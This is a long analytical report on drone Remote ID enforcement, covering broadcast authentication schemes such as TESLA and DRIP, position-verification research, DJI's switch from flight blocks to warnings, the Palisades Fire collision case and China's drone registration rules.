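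GAO also found that broadcasting did not give drone companies the live, networked data they needed for advanced operations such as traffic management. The FAA had expected industry to develop network Remote ID alongside the required broadcast. Representatives of commercial drone companies told GAO that industry was largely unwilling to do so because of practical problems such as signal interference. Choosing broadcast had made Remote ID cheaper and easier to defend in court, but it had also postponed the problem of managing drones beyond the pilot's sight.

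GAO made four recommendations, and both agencies agreed with them. By May 2026 it had closed two.

The FAA completed the interface, which it calls DiSCVR. According to documents it gave GAO in January 2026, authorised users can look up a drone's registration, compliance and flight authorisation, and an agreement gives parts of DHS access. The Department of Justice chose not to take part and has no direct access to the data. DiSCVR brings more officials closer to learning an owner's name than in 2022, when the court relied partly on the limits on access to names. Pillard had noted that the FAA would need to amend its public notice on these records, and invite comments, before police could match the data for purposes beyond aviation safety and security.

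In April 2026, GAO closed the recommendation on helping local police after the FAA showed it slides from a public safety conference held the month before in Williamsburg, Virginia. At the conference, FAA staff demonstrated an application that displays registration data for drones flying nearby. The demonstration shows that the tool exists, but it is weak evidence that many police departments know how to use it.

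GAO's recommendation on the DHS app remained open. In March 2025 DHS had described its work with the FAA on a plan and given 31 August 2025 as the expected completion date, but GAO has recorded no further progress. The recommendation on networked data also remained open. In May 2026 the FAA told GAO that its coming rule on BVLOS flight would specify who should provide live data on drones and how. The FAA had reopened the draft rule for comments in February, more than five years after it removed the internet requirement from Remote ID.

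## Whether a broadcast identity can be trusted, 2021 to 2026

The FAA's registration tools for police start from a serial number an officer has picked up by radio. If someone else's transmitter sent that number, the officer will find the wrong person in the register. An ordinary Remote ID message carries no signature, so a receiver cannot tell who sent it, and the position it gives is whatever the sender's equipment put there.

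Veara, Moy and colleagues (2025), in *TBRD*, describe how replayed broadcasts could incriminate a law-abiding pilot. Someone could record the pilot's broadcasts and transmit them again beside a stadium during a temporary flight ban. The police would then see an illegal flight by a registered operator who may be at home. A smuggler could also fly to a prison under a harmless drone's identity. Webb, Bjorkman and colleagues (2026), in *Remote ID Spoofing-Aware Trajectory Planning for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, warn that if drones use Remote ID to avoid each other, false positions could bring aircraft too close together.

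Shelby (2026) points out in *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* that ASTM's F3411, the radio format manufacturers generally use, has room for authentication data but does not require any. The format's optional signature method relies on an online verification service, so an officer without a phone signal could not use it.

### Signatures and delayed keys

A drone could sign its broadcasts with a secret key, as India's server was meant to sign flight permissions, and a receiver could check the signature with the matching public key. A recorded message would still pass, so the receiver would also have to check that the time in the message was current.

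Signatures take up space in very small messages and use processor time and battery power. Someone who captures a drone and extracts its secret key can sign as that drone until the registry cancels the key.

A message authentication code, a short check value that the sender computes from the message and a secret key, takes less computation than a digital signature. But a receiver needs the same key to check it, and anyone who has the key can forge messages. TESLA, an existing protocol for authenticating broadcasts, avoids this problem by revealing each key only after the drone has stopped using it.

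Before the flight, the pilot's phone picks a random final key and works backwards with a one-way function H, so that

Kᵢ₋₁ = H(Kᵢ)

Anyone can calculate an earlier key from a later one, but the reverse is infeasible. The phone deposits the first key in the chain, K₀, with a trusted server. In the third second of the flight, the drone sends its position with a code computed from K₃, which no receiver has yet. In the fourth second, it sends a new position and reveals K₃. A receiver that stored the earlier message can now use K₃ to check its code, then apply H three times to K₃ and see whether the result is K₀.

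A forger who learns K₃ from the fourth message is too late to use it, because receivers accept that key only for messages that arrived in the third second. If a receiver misses the fourth message because of poor reception, it can still calculate K₃ from K₄, which the fifth message reveals.

### The TBRD tests

Europe's Galileo navigation satellites have officially used TESLA since July 2025. Veara and colleagues adapted it to Remote ID in a system called TBRD. A protected area of the pilot's phone generates the keys, and the server stores K₀ with the drone's identity and the flight times. At one 32-byte key per second, a 30-minute flight needs 1,800 keys, or about 58 kilobytes. An offline observer can record the broadcasts and query the server later. Someone who captures the drone gets only the keys for that flight.

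The team measured the power and time needed by TBRD's authentication code and by an elliptic-curve digital signature with a 512-bit key. They ran both on an ESP32-S3, a small circuit board of a kind already common in Remote ID modules. The last row below is the product of their power and time figures.

| Measure | TBRD | 512-bit signature |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication data per message | 68 bytes | 139 bytes |
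| Computing time | 10 ms | 1.2 s |
| Average power | 129 mW | 216 mW |
| Energy per message | About 1.3 mJ | About 259 mJ |

At 1.2 seconds per signature, the board was too slow for the required one message per second. But the comparison favors TBRD, because the team chose an unusually heavy signature to match the theoretical strength of their code. A common alternative, Ed25519, produces a 64-byte signature and is strong enough for most purposes. Compared with Ed25519, TBRD would save little or no space and its speed advantage would probably be smaller, but it would still limit the damage from a captured drone.

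The team also simulated four drones that started at the corners of a 40-metre square and flew to the opposite corners, using Remote ID to avoid each other. With ordinary messages, five false drones made all four change course, although none collided. With TBRD, the drones ignored ten false drones whose sender knew the protocol but had not registered any keys with the server. The simulation sent its messages over a computer network and did not model radio interference or lost packets.

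A one-second delay is harmless to a police officer but could matter a great deal for collision avoidance. Two drones approaching each other at 15 metres per second each would close 30 metres before either could reject a false message. A Wi-Fi transmitter may also have to wait for a free channel, and the drone must discard any message it cannot send before that message's second ends, or a forger could exploit the key. In the prototype, the team moved the key file by hand instead of building a secure link between phone and drone, and once a flight outlasts its keys, the drone goes back to unauthenticated messages.

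### DRIP and the missing registries

TBRD depends on a server that every observer trusts. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, designed a fuller system of registries for this purpose. *Drone Remote Identification Protocol (DRIP) Architecture* (Card, Wiethuechter and colleagues, 2023) describes how it would work.

Under DRIP, a drone broadcasts a 16-byte tag calculated from its public key. The tag also shows which registry holds the drone's record. The drone can prove that it holds the matching secret key by sending as few as 88 bytes: the tag, two timestamps and an Ed25519 signature. This fits within the 200 bytes that F3411 leaves for DRIP's authentication data.

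A careful observer checks three things. The first is the registry's signature, which shows that the tag is registered. A phone can check this offline if it has stored the registries' public keys in advance. Card and colleagues insist on this check because the tag is short enough for a well-equipped attacker to find a different key pair that produces the same tag. The second is the drone's signature, which must cover something that changes constantly, such as the drone's position, because an attacker could easily record and replay a signature on fixed data. The third is whether the observer can see a drone where the signed message places it.

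A large, dangerous drone could defeat even these checks by carrying a small, properly registered one, which Card and colleagues call a "false flag". The signature would be genuine and the position correct, but the observer would be looking at the wrong aircraft. Because this trick is possible, they leave secure storage of the drone's secret key outside the scope of the design.

To adopt DRIP, manufacturers would have to put keys and signing software into their firmware, and someone would have to run registries at two levels and vet the people who register. Receiver apps would need the registries' keys and a way to check which keys had been cancelled. Regulators would also have to require signatures eventually, because as long as unsigned messages are legal, a forger can leave the signature out without raising much suspicion.

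The technical documents are largely finished. *DRIP Entity Tag (DET) Authentication Formats and Protocols for Broadcast Remote Identification* (Wiethuechter, Card and Moskowitz) defines the signed messages. *DRIP Entity Tags (DETs) in the Domain Name System* (Wiethuechter and Reid, 2025) describes how to look up tags through the system that translates internet names into addresses. When the IETF's steering group, the IESG, approved the second document, it recorded that the responsible director knew of no full implementation and that few people had taken part in the work.

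The IETF closed its Drone Remote ID Protocol (DRIP) working group on 9 June 2026, after six years and five published documents. According to the closing note on the page *Concluded WG Drone Remote ID Protocol (drip)*, all the planned work is complete. The same page links to an experimental version from Linköping University in Sweden. Three days after the closure, someone reported on the IETF mailing list that an email requesting a top-level registry allocation had bounced. Still, in October 2026, a contributor asked the list to review a draft on using TESLA authentication when a drone is in range only briefly.

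### Checking the position by signal strength

A drone's owner can hold a valid key and still sign a false position. To catch this, a receiver has to measure something that depends on where the transmitter really is. Dickerson, Guvenc and colleagues (2026), in *RSS-Based Verification of Drone Remote ID Position Claims with Unknown Transmit Power*, use the strength of the radio signal, which every Remote ID receiver already measures. Their October 2026 study starts from a standard model of how a signal weakens with distance:

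P = β − 10γ log₁₀(d)

P is the received power, d is the distance in metres, and γ describes how quickly the signal fades in the surroundings. β is the power a receiver would measure one metre from the drone, so it depends on the transmitter. Real readings vary randomly around the calculated power because of reflections and obstacles.

Engineers measure power in dBm, a scale on which every increase of 10 means ten times the power. Suppose that γ is 2, roughly its value in open air, and that a 10-milliwatt transmitter gives β = −30 dBm. From 100 metres away, a receiver measures −30 − 40 = −70 dBm. A 1-watt transmitter is a hundred times as powerful, so its β is −10 dBm, and from 1,000 metres away the receiver also measures −10 − 60 = −70 dBm. Remote ID messages do not include the transmitter's power, so signal strength at a single receiver is not enough to distinguish a drone with a weak transmitter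 nearby from one with a powerful transmitter ten times as far away.

A second receiver helps because the unknown transmitter power affects both readings equally. If the first drone is 200 metres from receiver A and 400 metres from receiver B, A measures about −76 dBm and B about −82 dBm. With the stronger transmitter, both readings would rise by 20 decibels (dB), but A's would still be 6 dB higher. If the broadcast places the drone 400 metres from A and 200 metres from B, B's reading should be 6 dB higher. The measured difference between the receivers is therefore 12 dB away from the difference the broadcast implies, whatever the transmitter power.

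One pair of readings is weak evidence, however. Dickerson and colleagues assume random variation of 3.4 dB per reading, so the difference between two readings typically varies by 4.8 dB. Averaging 20 messages would reduce this to about 1.1 dB. Two receivers also cannot rule out many false positions, because every point twice as far from B as from A gives the same difference. More receivers rule out most of these points, but the system must also estimate γ from the readings, which leaves less information for checking the position.

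Dickerson and colleagues' test plots the readings against the logarithm of the distances that the broadcast implies. If the broadcast positions are true, the readings should scatter around a straight line whose slope and height account for the unknown γ and β. The test looks for the kind of departure from this line that a small shift in position would cause. The team derived the test's false alarm rate mathematically, so an operator would not have to recalibrate the test by simulation at each site.

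A simulation placed six receivers in a ring of 600 metres radius around a protected site. A drone flew past at 12 metres per second, 90 metres up, and broadcast a position 200 metres from its true one. After 20 seconds, the test caught the false position 67 per cent of the time, with a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand. The calculated maximum for any method using the same information was 85 per cent. An older approach, which estimates the drone's position and measures its distance from the broadcast one, caught the false position only 1 per cent of the time, even with ten times as many false alarms.

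A rate of one false alarm in a thousand checks may still be too high for a busy site. If the system checks ten drones that are broadcasting correct information every 20 seconds, it makes 1,800 checks and raises about two false alarms an hour.

A false position can be harder to detect when it is further from the true one. As the false position moves further away, its distances from the six receivers become nearly equal, and the unknown transmitter power and fading can explain almost any remaining mismatch. In the simulated layout, when the false position lay directly outward from the site, no method of this kind could detect it 90 per cent of the time at the chosen false-alarm rate, however far away it was. Knowing the transmitter's power would increase the evidence in the worst direction ninefold. But a dishonest sender could also falsify a power figure in the message, so receivers would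 need a reliable source for it, such as a certified power class for each model.

Card and colleagues suggest a cruder check that would help detect the largest falsehoods about position. Broadcast Remote ID typically reaches about 1 km, so a message that places the drone much further from the receiver is suspect. They also propose comparing the signal's arrival times at several receivers. This method does not depend on signal power, but it needs very accurate clocks, because radio waves travel 300 metres in a millionth of a second.

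The receivers' layout also matters. In the simulations, three receivers could never verify a hovering drone, and six could not do so near the middle of the ring, where the drone is almost equally far from every receiver. The best radius for the ring was about equal to the drone's distance from the site. A ring with half or twice that radius needed 4 to 11 times as many messages. Receivers along an airport's perimeter fence might therefore be in the wrong place for drones farther out.

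All these results come from simulation. Dickerson and colleagues assumed that the receivers were calibrated, the error in the broadcast position was constant, the transmitter's power was fixed, and the random variation in each reading was independent of the others. In practice, a building may weaken 20 messages in a row, which would then provide much less information than 20 independent measurements. A sender could also vary the power to mislead the receivers. The team plans to study both problems and to test the method outdoors.

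### Who may learn where the pilot stands

Remote ID broadcasts reveal the pilot's position, so better authentication would make them more useful both to the police and to anyone nearby who wants to confront the pilot. DJI's older broadcast, DroneID, had the same weakness. Shelby describes research which found that DroneID was not encrypted, despite DJI's claims, and that anyone with suitable radio equipment could therefore locate both the drone and its operator. *DJI drone IDs are not encrypted* (2022) reached the same conclusion.

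A permanent serial number also lets anyone who records it regularly build up a history of the drone's flights. Someone who then sees the owner with the drone just once can put a name to that history. A pseudonym that changes from flight to flight makes this harder. In 2021, Tedeschi, Sciancalepore and Di Pietro proposed ARID, in which a drone broadcasts short-lived pseudonyms that only a trusted authority, such as the FAA, can link to the drone and its operator. *UAV Traffic Management* (2022) describes a similar scheme by Alsoliman, Rabiah and Levorato, which also lets an observer check that a drone has permission to be in an area without learning its whole route.

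Security researchers call this conditional privacy. *P3CDA* (2026) defines the aim as letting drones authenticate anonymously while administrators can still trace and exclude malicious ones. Credentials that prove a drone is registered without revealing which one it is offer stronger anonymity, but they usually need too much computation for a small drone. Pseudonyms need less computation, although a drone that keeps many of them ready needs more storage.

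The pilot must trust whoever can trace a pseudonym back to the real identity. In ARID, that is the authority. In DRIP, a private registry must store the serial number behind each temporary tag, and Card and colleagues expect the companies that manage drone traffic to run these registries. A leak from a registry could expose the flight histories that the pseudonyms were meant to hide.

Even if a drone changes its broadcast identifier, a neighbour can work out whose it is if it takes off from the same garden every evening. DRIP's answer is to encrypt the pilot's position and let authorised observers obtain the key, or the decrypted position, from a server. If the drone loses its connection to its service provider, it must broadcast the position unencrypted, because observers nearby may have no connection either. Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Security Challenges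 and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)*, describe another scheme, SNELL, which also encrypts the pilot's location, but they find that regulators have not adopted any standard privacy scheme. The FAA had already rejected encryption in 2021.

Both kinds of protection make it harder for the public to hold operators to account. With a permanent number, a resident can show that the same drone hovered outside a window on ten evenings. With pseudonyms, the resident has to persuade the authority to link the flights, which is especially difficult if the drone belongs to the authority or to the police. Encrypting the pilot's position hinders the police more than changing the pseudonym for each flight, because they can have a pseudonym traced, but an officer without a connection could no longer walk straight to a pilot whose position is encrypted.

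### What silence means

Unsigned messages may be good enough for everyday enforcement. Most careless pilots have no reason to forge anything, so a broadcast from a compliant drone will usually lead to its registered owner. An officer who also sees the drone at the broadcast position and finds the pilot at the reported control station has much stronger evidence than the broadcast alone. Shelby treats an unauthenticated broadcast as a weak signal that can support other evidence but not replace it.

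Signatures and position checks would help receivers reject false broadcasts, but they would not reveal a drone if no broadcast reaches the receiver. The drone may be exempt, home-built or out of range, or its owner may have disabled the transmitter, which China's anti-tampering rules address. Card and colleagues also consider the signal trivial to jam, and DRIP includes no measures to prevent jamming.

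How much an airport can infer from receiving no broadcast depends on the kind of drone it is worried about. Suppose its staff think there is a 10 per cent chance that an ordinary drone is nearby, and their receivers would pick up nine out of ten such drones. If they receive no broadcast, the chance falls to about 1 per cent. But if they think there is a 10 per cent chance of a deliberate intruder, and only one in ten intruders would broadcast, receiving no broadcast lowers the chance only to about 9 per cent.

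## DJI stops blocking flights, 2024 and 2025

A geofence works whether or not the drone broadcasts anything, so DJI's no-fly zones also covered small models that are exempt from Remote ID. In January 2024 DJI began replacing most of those zones in Europe with warnings that the pilot can dismiss. It did the same in the United States a year later and announced the change for its other foreign markets in November 2025.

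### From blocks to warnings

DJI (2024) announced on 4 January that official zone data would gradually replace its own in most consumer, enterprise and agricultural models. The first ten countries were Belgium, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Denmark, France, Germany, Ireland, Lithuania, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, all of which had published their zones in the ED-269 format. DJI linked the change to EU law, which it said now required all manufacturers to let users download and display the official zones. However, that requirement covers only classes C1 to C3, and it did not oblige DJI to remove its geofence.

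Before the change, five kinds of DJI zone covered the area around Gatwick airport, according to *DJI Removes Majority Of Its Drone Geofencing Restrictions* by the drone dealer heliguy. Afterwards, only one remained, an "Enhanced Warning Zone" that matched the official restricted zone and its runway extensions. To take off there, a pilot has to respond to a prompt in the app but does not need a verified account or an internet connection.

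DJI extended the change to Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg in June 2024, and to the remaining EU countries in January 2025. It made the change in the United States on 13 January 2025, replacing its own data with the FAA's and turning its Restricted Zones, which pilots could not unlock themselves, into Enhanced Warning Zones (DJI, 2025). DJI's old map had also covered prisons and power plants, so a site that the FAA does not list may have lost both its geofence and its warning.

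Owners received the new zones only if they connected the app to the internet and tapped "Update". They had previously been able to avoid new geofences by skipping updates, but those who skipped this one kept the old geofence.

On 17 November 2025, DJI (2025) announced that it would reclassify the no-fly zones in "all remaining international markets", starting that day with consumer and enterprise drones. Agricultural drones would follow through firmware updates from December, and the service that handled unlocking requests would close in early 2026. DJI did not say whether the change included mainland China, its home market. In April 2026, the training company Drone Pilot Ground School still described the American zones as warnings in *DJI FlySafe & Geo Zones* (2026).

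If DJI kept to its timetable, by late 2026 its geofence remained abroad mainly in drones that had not received the new data and in some old models. In Europe, owners of the Inspire 1, the Matrice 100 and 600, and the Phantom 3 and earlier Phantoms still had to ask DJI to unlock a restricted zone, although they no longer had to attach proof of permission. DJI did not explain in its November announcement how these owners would unlock a zone after the service closed.

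### DJI's reasons

Adam Welsh, DJI's head of global policy, compared drones with light aircraft in an interview with The Verge, summarised in PetaPixel's *DJI Says Getting Rid of No-Fly Zones Will Aid Emergency Services* (2025). He said that a Cessna does not stop its pilot from flying anywhere, and that the pilot has to know where flight is legal. The law does hold pilots responsible, but it also did in 2015, when DJI still blocked them by default, so this principle does not explain why the company changed its policy. The comparison also leaves out training, since a Cessna pilot must earn a licence.

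Welsh also argued that no regulator had chosen to require geofencing, which is true of the United States and the EU. The FAA confirmed to several news organisations that it does not require geofencing. According to Videomaker's *DJI explains why it dropped no-fly zones*, Welsh added that French and American manufacturers had never built in such zones, so DJI was restricting its customers in a way some competitors were not. This is a fair commercial point but weak evidence about safety. The FAA had declined to impose a mandate mostly for practical reasons, and DJI itself had argued against one.

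The company's third argument was that Remote ID now gives the authorities the tools to enforce the rules. Unlike a geofence, a broadcast does not keep a drone out of a closed area, and GAO had found seven months earlier that the police agencies it contacted knew little about Remote ID. American hobby drones under 250 g are also exempt from Remote ID. As Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) pointed out, DJI's geofence had covered these drones, and their owners can switch Remote ID off. For these models, its lightest and most popular, DJI replaced the block with only a warning.

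DJI had stronger evidence that unlocking caused delays. A commercial pilot could get FAA approval through LAANC within seconds and still have to wait for DJI staff to review an application for an unlocking licence. DroneDJ's *DJI's global drone geofencing update puts pilots in charge* (2025) reports waits of hours or days. Welsh estimated that about half of the urban area in the United States lies in controlled airspace, so even a roof inspection could need both approvals.

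Waiting for an unlock could be dangerous for emergency crews. Wayne Baker, who works with public safety agencies for DJI, described a search for a missing autistic child in bad weather, when there was no time to submit permissions. DJI knew of no documented case in which an unlocking delay had caused a death, according to DroneXL (2025), but it pointed to more than 1,000 successful rescues with drones since 2013. Those rescues show that drones are useful in emergencies, but they happened while the geofence was in place. The delays are a good reason to give fire brigades and search teams a permanent unlock or drones without a geofence, but a weaker reason to remove the geofence for hobbyists who have no permission to wait for.

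DJI's last reason was that its airport zones, drawn from Annex 14, the international standard for aerodromes, did not always match the FAA's airspace. Switching to the FAA's official data largely solves this problem, and DJI could have done that without removing the block. The drone would still have stopped pilots with permission, since its firmware does not check for LAANC approval, but there would have been fewer wrongly placed zones to unlock.

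Some American critics suggested that DJI had lifted its flight blocks in retaliation for a possible US ban on its new products. DJI denied that politics had played any part and said it had planned the American update months earlier but delayed it to make sure it worked properly. DJI had made the same change in Europe a year before, which supports this account. DJI also stood to save money, because it had kept staff on duty around the clock to process unlocking requests, but it said that cost was not a primary consideration.

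### The case for a default block

Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, had led the development of GEO, its 2015 geofencing system. He criticized the American change the day after it happened, writing that there was "substantial evidence over the years" that automatic geofencing based on risk had contributed significantly to aviation safety. He expected the change to matter most for pilots who know little about airspace restrictions. This was consistent with his earlier objection to strict geofencing, since GEO still blocked flights in the riskiest places. Engadget's quotations from his posts contain no figures, and DJI may own much of the evidence he had in mind.

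In NBC 7 San Diego's *Drone company's software will no longer stop flights over wildfires*, Brett Schreiber, a San Diego lawyer, said everybody knows a warning is "the least-effective option". Welsh replied that people with bad intentions would have disabled the geofence anyway, and that DJI had never claimed the geofence would stop all of them.

A former member of a counter-drone team gave a more concrete account in Commercial UAV News. Dozens of times, the team had detected a DJI drone inside the restricted airspace it was protecting and seen the drone or its controller go off and on again, evidently because the pilot was trying to work out why the motors would not start. The delay gave the team time to send police officers, who found the pilots and explained the restriction before anyone had taken off. Keeping a drone's motors off also avoids the danger to other aircraft and people below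 that can come from jamming it or forcing it down.

The former team member still thought DJI was right that pilots are responsible for checking the airspace. Pilots had always been able to get around the zones with an unlocking code or a software or hardware hack. But many of the people the team encountered had used neither. They were standing in a closed area pressing the power button, which suggests they were confused more than determined to fly. There is no way to tell from the account how many of them would have turned back after a clear warning.

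An invented example shows how much that number matters. Suppose 100 people without permission try to take off in a closed zone. Of these, 80 don't know about the restriction, 15 know but will fly if it takes only one tap, and 5 will get round any block. If nine in ten of the first group obey a warning, the other 8 still take off, as do the remaining 20 people, making 28 flights. A reliable block reduces this to 5, and Welsh's argument about bad actors applies only to those 5.

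This calculation also leaves out the delay to authorized pilots. If 300 pilots with official permission want to use the same airspace, the block makes all of them wait. A warning could be the better choice around a busy city airport, where most requests may be lawful. The case for a block is much stronger over a wildfire, where very few private pilots have a legitimate reason to fly, but DJI made the same change for both.

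### The Palisades collision

The Palisades Fire broke out in Los Angeles on 7 January 2025, before the American update arrived, and the FAA banned drone flights near it and the county's other fires. On 9 January, Peter Tripp Akemann, a computer game developer from Culver City, launched a drone from the top floor of a Santa Monica car park towards Pacific Palisades to look at the damage. His lawyer later said he wanted to know whether a friend's house had survived.

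Akemann flew the drone at least 2,500 metres and lost sight of it, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (2025). The drone then hit a firefighting plane that the government of Quebec had sent to help. Two crew members were on board. AIN (2025) identifies the drone as a DJI Mini 3 Pro and the plane as a Canadair CL-415 "Super Scooper", which fills its tanks by skimming the surface of a lake or the sea.

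The drone made a hole of about 3 by 6 inches (8 by 15 cm) in the left wing. The crew landed safely at Van Nuys Airport, where mechanics found the damage. The authorities halted all firefighting flights for 30 minutes while they checked for other drones. The plane was out of service for four days, and repairs cost at least $65,169.

Investigators had the broken drone, but it may not have been broadcasting Remote ID. DJI gave the FBI the owner's email address and shipping details. At the sentencing, the prosecutor said Akemann did not admit owning the drone until after the FBI searched his home. His lawyer replied that Akemann had not known about the collision and had assumed the drone ran out of power or hit a tree.

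Akemann agreed to plead guilty to one misdemeanour count of unsafe operation of an unmanned aircraft, which carries up to a year in prison, and to do 150 hours of community service for wildfire relief. Prosecutors asked for 30 days in prison and the defence for none. On 15 September 2025, Judge Michael Fitzgerald imposed 14 days, followed by 30 days of home detention, according to KESQ's *Man who crashed drone into Super Scooper during Palisades Fire* (2025). He also ordered a $9,500 fine and $147,000 in restitution for the repairs and the rent Los Angeles County had paid for the grounded plane. Few misdemeanours lead to prison, but Fitzgerald said the collision could have brought the plane down and a prison term was necessary to deter others, according to Courthouse News' *LA County man gets two weeks over drone crash* (2025).

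The collision happened on 9 January, four days before DJI released its American update, so the update cannot have caused it. The old geofence, which was meant to block flights over forest fires, was still in use but did not stop this one.

In a statement quoted in NBC Los Angeles' *Man agrees to plead guilty in drone collision with Super Scooper* (2025), Akemann's lawyers cited his "reliance on the DJI Drone's geo fencing safeguard feature" and the feature's failure as a mitigating factor. The Courthouse News account of the sentencing does not mention this claim.

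Such a failure is plausible because the fire restriction was only days old, and a DJI drone needed an internet connection before the flight to load it, as DroneXL explained in a passage quoted in Hunterbrook Media's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*. The pilot may instead have switched the geofence off or declined an update, or DJI's map may have been wrong. If the data never reached the drone, a warning would have failed too, because the new system also needs a connection to load temporary restrictions, which the firefighting agencies send to the FAA.

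The case does not fit DJI's argument that geofencing fails mainly against bad actors. The authorities found no evidence that Akemann meant to hit the plane, and the head of the FBI's Los Angeles office spoke of a lack of common sense and ignorance of a pilot's duties. Akemann was much like the owner of the drone that hit an Army helicopter near Staten Island in 2017, who had also flown out of sight during a temporary restriction. A geofence should help pilots like these most. If Akemann did rely on geofencing, the case also shows that a pilot who expects the software to stop the drone may not check the airspace at all.

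### Did geofencing keep drones out?

Cal Fire, California's fire service, counted 125 reported drone incursions over wildfires from 2018 to 2024, or about 18 a year. In January 2025 there were 168 in a few days over the Palisades and Eaton fires. All of them came before DJI's update, so geofencing did not keep drones away from these fires.

The figures do not show how many flights it prevented, because drones that never took off are not counted. They also do not separate DJI's drones from other makes, or drones with current map data from those without it. The Los Angeles fires burned beside a huge city where many drone owners may have wanted to see their own neighbourhoods, whereas most earlier wildfires burned in less populated areas. More people were also watching the sky, particularly after the collision. A comparison with a later year's fires would have the same problems.

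In January 2025, DJI defended warnings as safe enough by saying that similar updates in Europe had produced "no evidence of increased risk", but it published no data with the claim. The lack of evidence is reassuring only if someone looked for an increase using a method that could detect one.

The staggered European rollout makes such a test possible. A researcher could compare the ten countries that changed in January 2024 with those that kept the block until January 2025. If E₁ and E₂ are the average monthly incursions in the early countries before and after the change, and L₁ and L₂ are the figures for the late countries in the same periods, the estimated effect is

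(E₂ − E₁) − (L₂ − L₁)

If incursions rose from 20 to 27 a month in the countries where DJI changed its software early, and from 20 to 25 in those where it did so later, general growth in drone use would explain five of the seven extra incursions in the early countries. The software change might explain the other two.

This comparison works only if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, which is doubtful. The early countries already had digital maps ready, so their pilots may also have had better information. New EU rules on class-marked drones took full effect in the same month as DJI's first update, which would make it hard to separate the effect of removing the block from that of adding a legally required warning.

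Sighting reports, which the FAA collects from airline pilots and others, are also often impossible to verify, as those at Gatwick were in 2018. Publicity can increase the number of reports even if the number of drones stays the same. So can a new detection system, by revealing flights that previously went unnoticed.

The gradual update would also hide part of any effect. NBC 7 puts DJI's share of the world market at about 70 per cent. If that share applies to drones near American airports, and half of DJI's owners had installed the new data after a few months, only 35 per cent of drones would have changed from blocking to warning. If incursions by those drones rose by 40 per cent, total incursions would rise by only 14 per cent. If half of all sighting reports were actually of birds, balloons or aeroplanes, the rise in reports would shrink to 7 per cent, which ordinary year-to-year variation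 could easily hide.

Radio receivers would provide better evidence than eyewitnesses. The counter-drone team described in Commercial UAV News could detect DJI drones on the ground before they took off. A protected site with similar records could calculate what share of the DJI drones switched on inside its zone then took off, before and after January 2025. It would need to exclude authorized flights and note which drones still had the old data. This comparison could test the former team member's prediction that incidents would "most certainly" increase.

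## China requires activation and live reporting, 2024 to 2026

China, DJI's home country, was introducing a take-off lock while the company was replacing its flight blocks abroad with warnings. Since 1 May 2026, a new drone in China must stay on the ground until its owner has registered it under their real name. In flight, it must report its position to a state platform every second.

### The Interim Regulations

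The legal basis is the State Council's *无人驾驶航空器飞行管理暂行条例* (2023), known in English as the Interim Regulations. China's cabinet issued them jointly with the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, and they took effect on 1 January 2024. They sort drones into five classes:

| Class | Weight | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| Micro | Under 250 g empty | Flies no higher than 50 m and no faster than 40 km/h, with a low-power radio |
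| Light | Up to 4 kg empty and 7 kg at take-off | No faster than 100 km/h |
| Small | Up to 15 kg empty and 25 kg at take-off | No speed limit in the definition |
| Medium | Up to 150 kg at take-off | Not in a lower class |
| Large | Over 150 kg at take-off | None |

To count as micro, a drone must meet a speed limit as well as a weight limit. The Mini 5 Pro meets the weight limit, but its top speed of about 65 km/h puts it in the light class unless DJI slows it down for the Chinese market. Micro, light and small drones must also let a person take control at any time. Read literally, this rule puts a 1 kg drone that nobody can override in the medium class, which needs airworthiness approval.

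Pilots may fly drones in the three lower classes without applying first if they stay below 120 metres and outside controlled airspace. Controlled airspace includes the areas around airports, military sites, borders, power plants, petrol stations, ports, motorways and electrified railways, and can cover much of a city. Some flights, such as those over crowds or from a moving vehicle, need approval anywhere.

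To enter controlled airspace, the pilot must normally apply by noon the day before. The air traffic authority answers by 9 pm that day, and the pilot must check with it again an hour before take-off. For urgent rescue work, the crew applies 30 minutes before take-off and gets an answer 20 minutes later. In the most urgent cases, it can apply at any time.

Experts who discussed the regulations in July 2023 welcomed the open airspace. According to the Chinese news site Huanqiu, they believed that most illegal flights were not malicious, and that pilots had broken the rules mainly because the approval process was too complicated for ordinary people. If they were right, a clear map might prevent more violations than a software lock.

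The regulations also require every drone above the micro class to send its identity to a state platform, and micro, light and small drones to broadcast it by radio. The Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) opened its platform, called UOM, on the day the regulations took effect (Zhao, 2023, *民航局:UOM平台明日上线,所有民用无人机用户须实名登记*). The owner of a drone made before 2024 that cannot report automatically must apply for approval before every flight.

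The fines for ordinary breaches are small. Flying an unregistered drone can bring a fine of up to 200 yuan (about $29), or 2,000 to 20,000 yuan in serious cases. Police can impose these fines only if they find the pilot, while a lock works without police involvement.

### An electronic fence that may only warn

*China publishes first mandatory national standard for civil drone industry* (Xinhua, 2023) reports that GB 42590-2023, a product safety standard, covers 17 areas, including electronic fences. *Research on the Standardization Development of Civil Drones* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that when a light or small drone detects an actual or likely conflict with a defined area, it must notify the operator, warn the operator or automatically carry out a preset flight response. A manufacturer can therefore comply with a warning alone, much as in the EU, which makes the requirement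 weaker than the geofence its name suggests. The clause does not cover micro drones.

The Interim Regulations suggest that a drone must do more than show a message on a screen. They define light and small drones as able to control their own height and horizontal range through measures "such as" electronic fences, which a message alone cannot do. The regulations also require pilots to update their fence data before flying, but the product standard lets the manufacturer decide whether that data will stop the drone.

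In December 2025, DJI still blocked some flights in China, at least based on height. Its customer service told Qilu Evening News (2025) that flights above 120 metres needed advance approval and that each unlock had its own tracking code.

The authorities gave the geofence priority over most other safety features. They brought forward the starting date for the geofence and most of the standard from June to January 2024, and put the geofence on the list for market inspections. The China Quality Certification Centre (CQC), a testing body, requires factories to check the geofence on every drone they make under its scheme. CQC's *民用无人驾驶航空器系统安全认证规则* (2021), revised in 2025 and based on the new standard, requires only a sample test of the other 16 areas at least once a year. But Zhao and colleagues found that some manufacturers did not understand the mandatory standards and some products had not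 gone through certification.

### Activation under GB 46761-2025

DJI began restricting unregistered drones in China two years before the law required every manufacturer to do so. According to DJI's *China Compliance Sample* (2024), a guide for app developers, a drone bought and activated since 1 January 2024 cannot take off normally in mainland China until the owner registers it on UOM and loads the registration into the aircraft.

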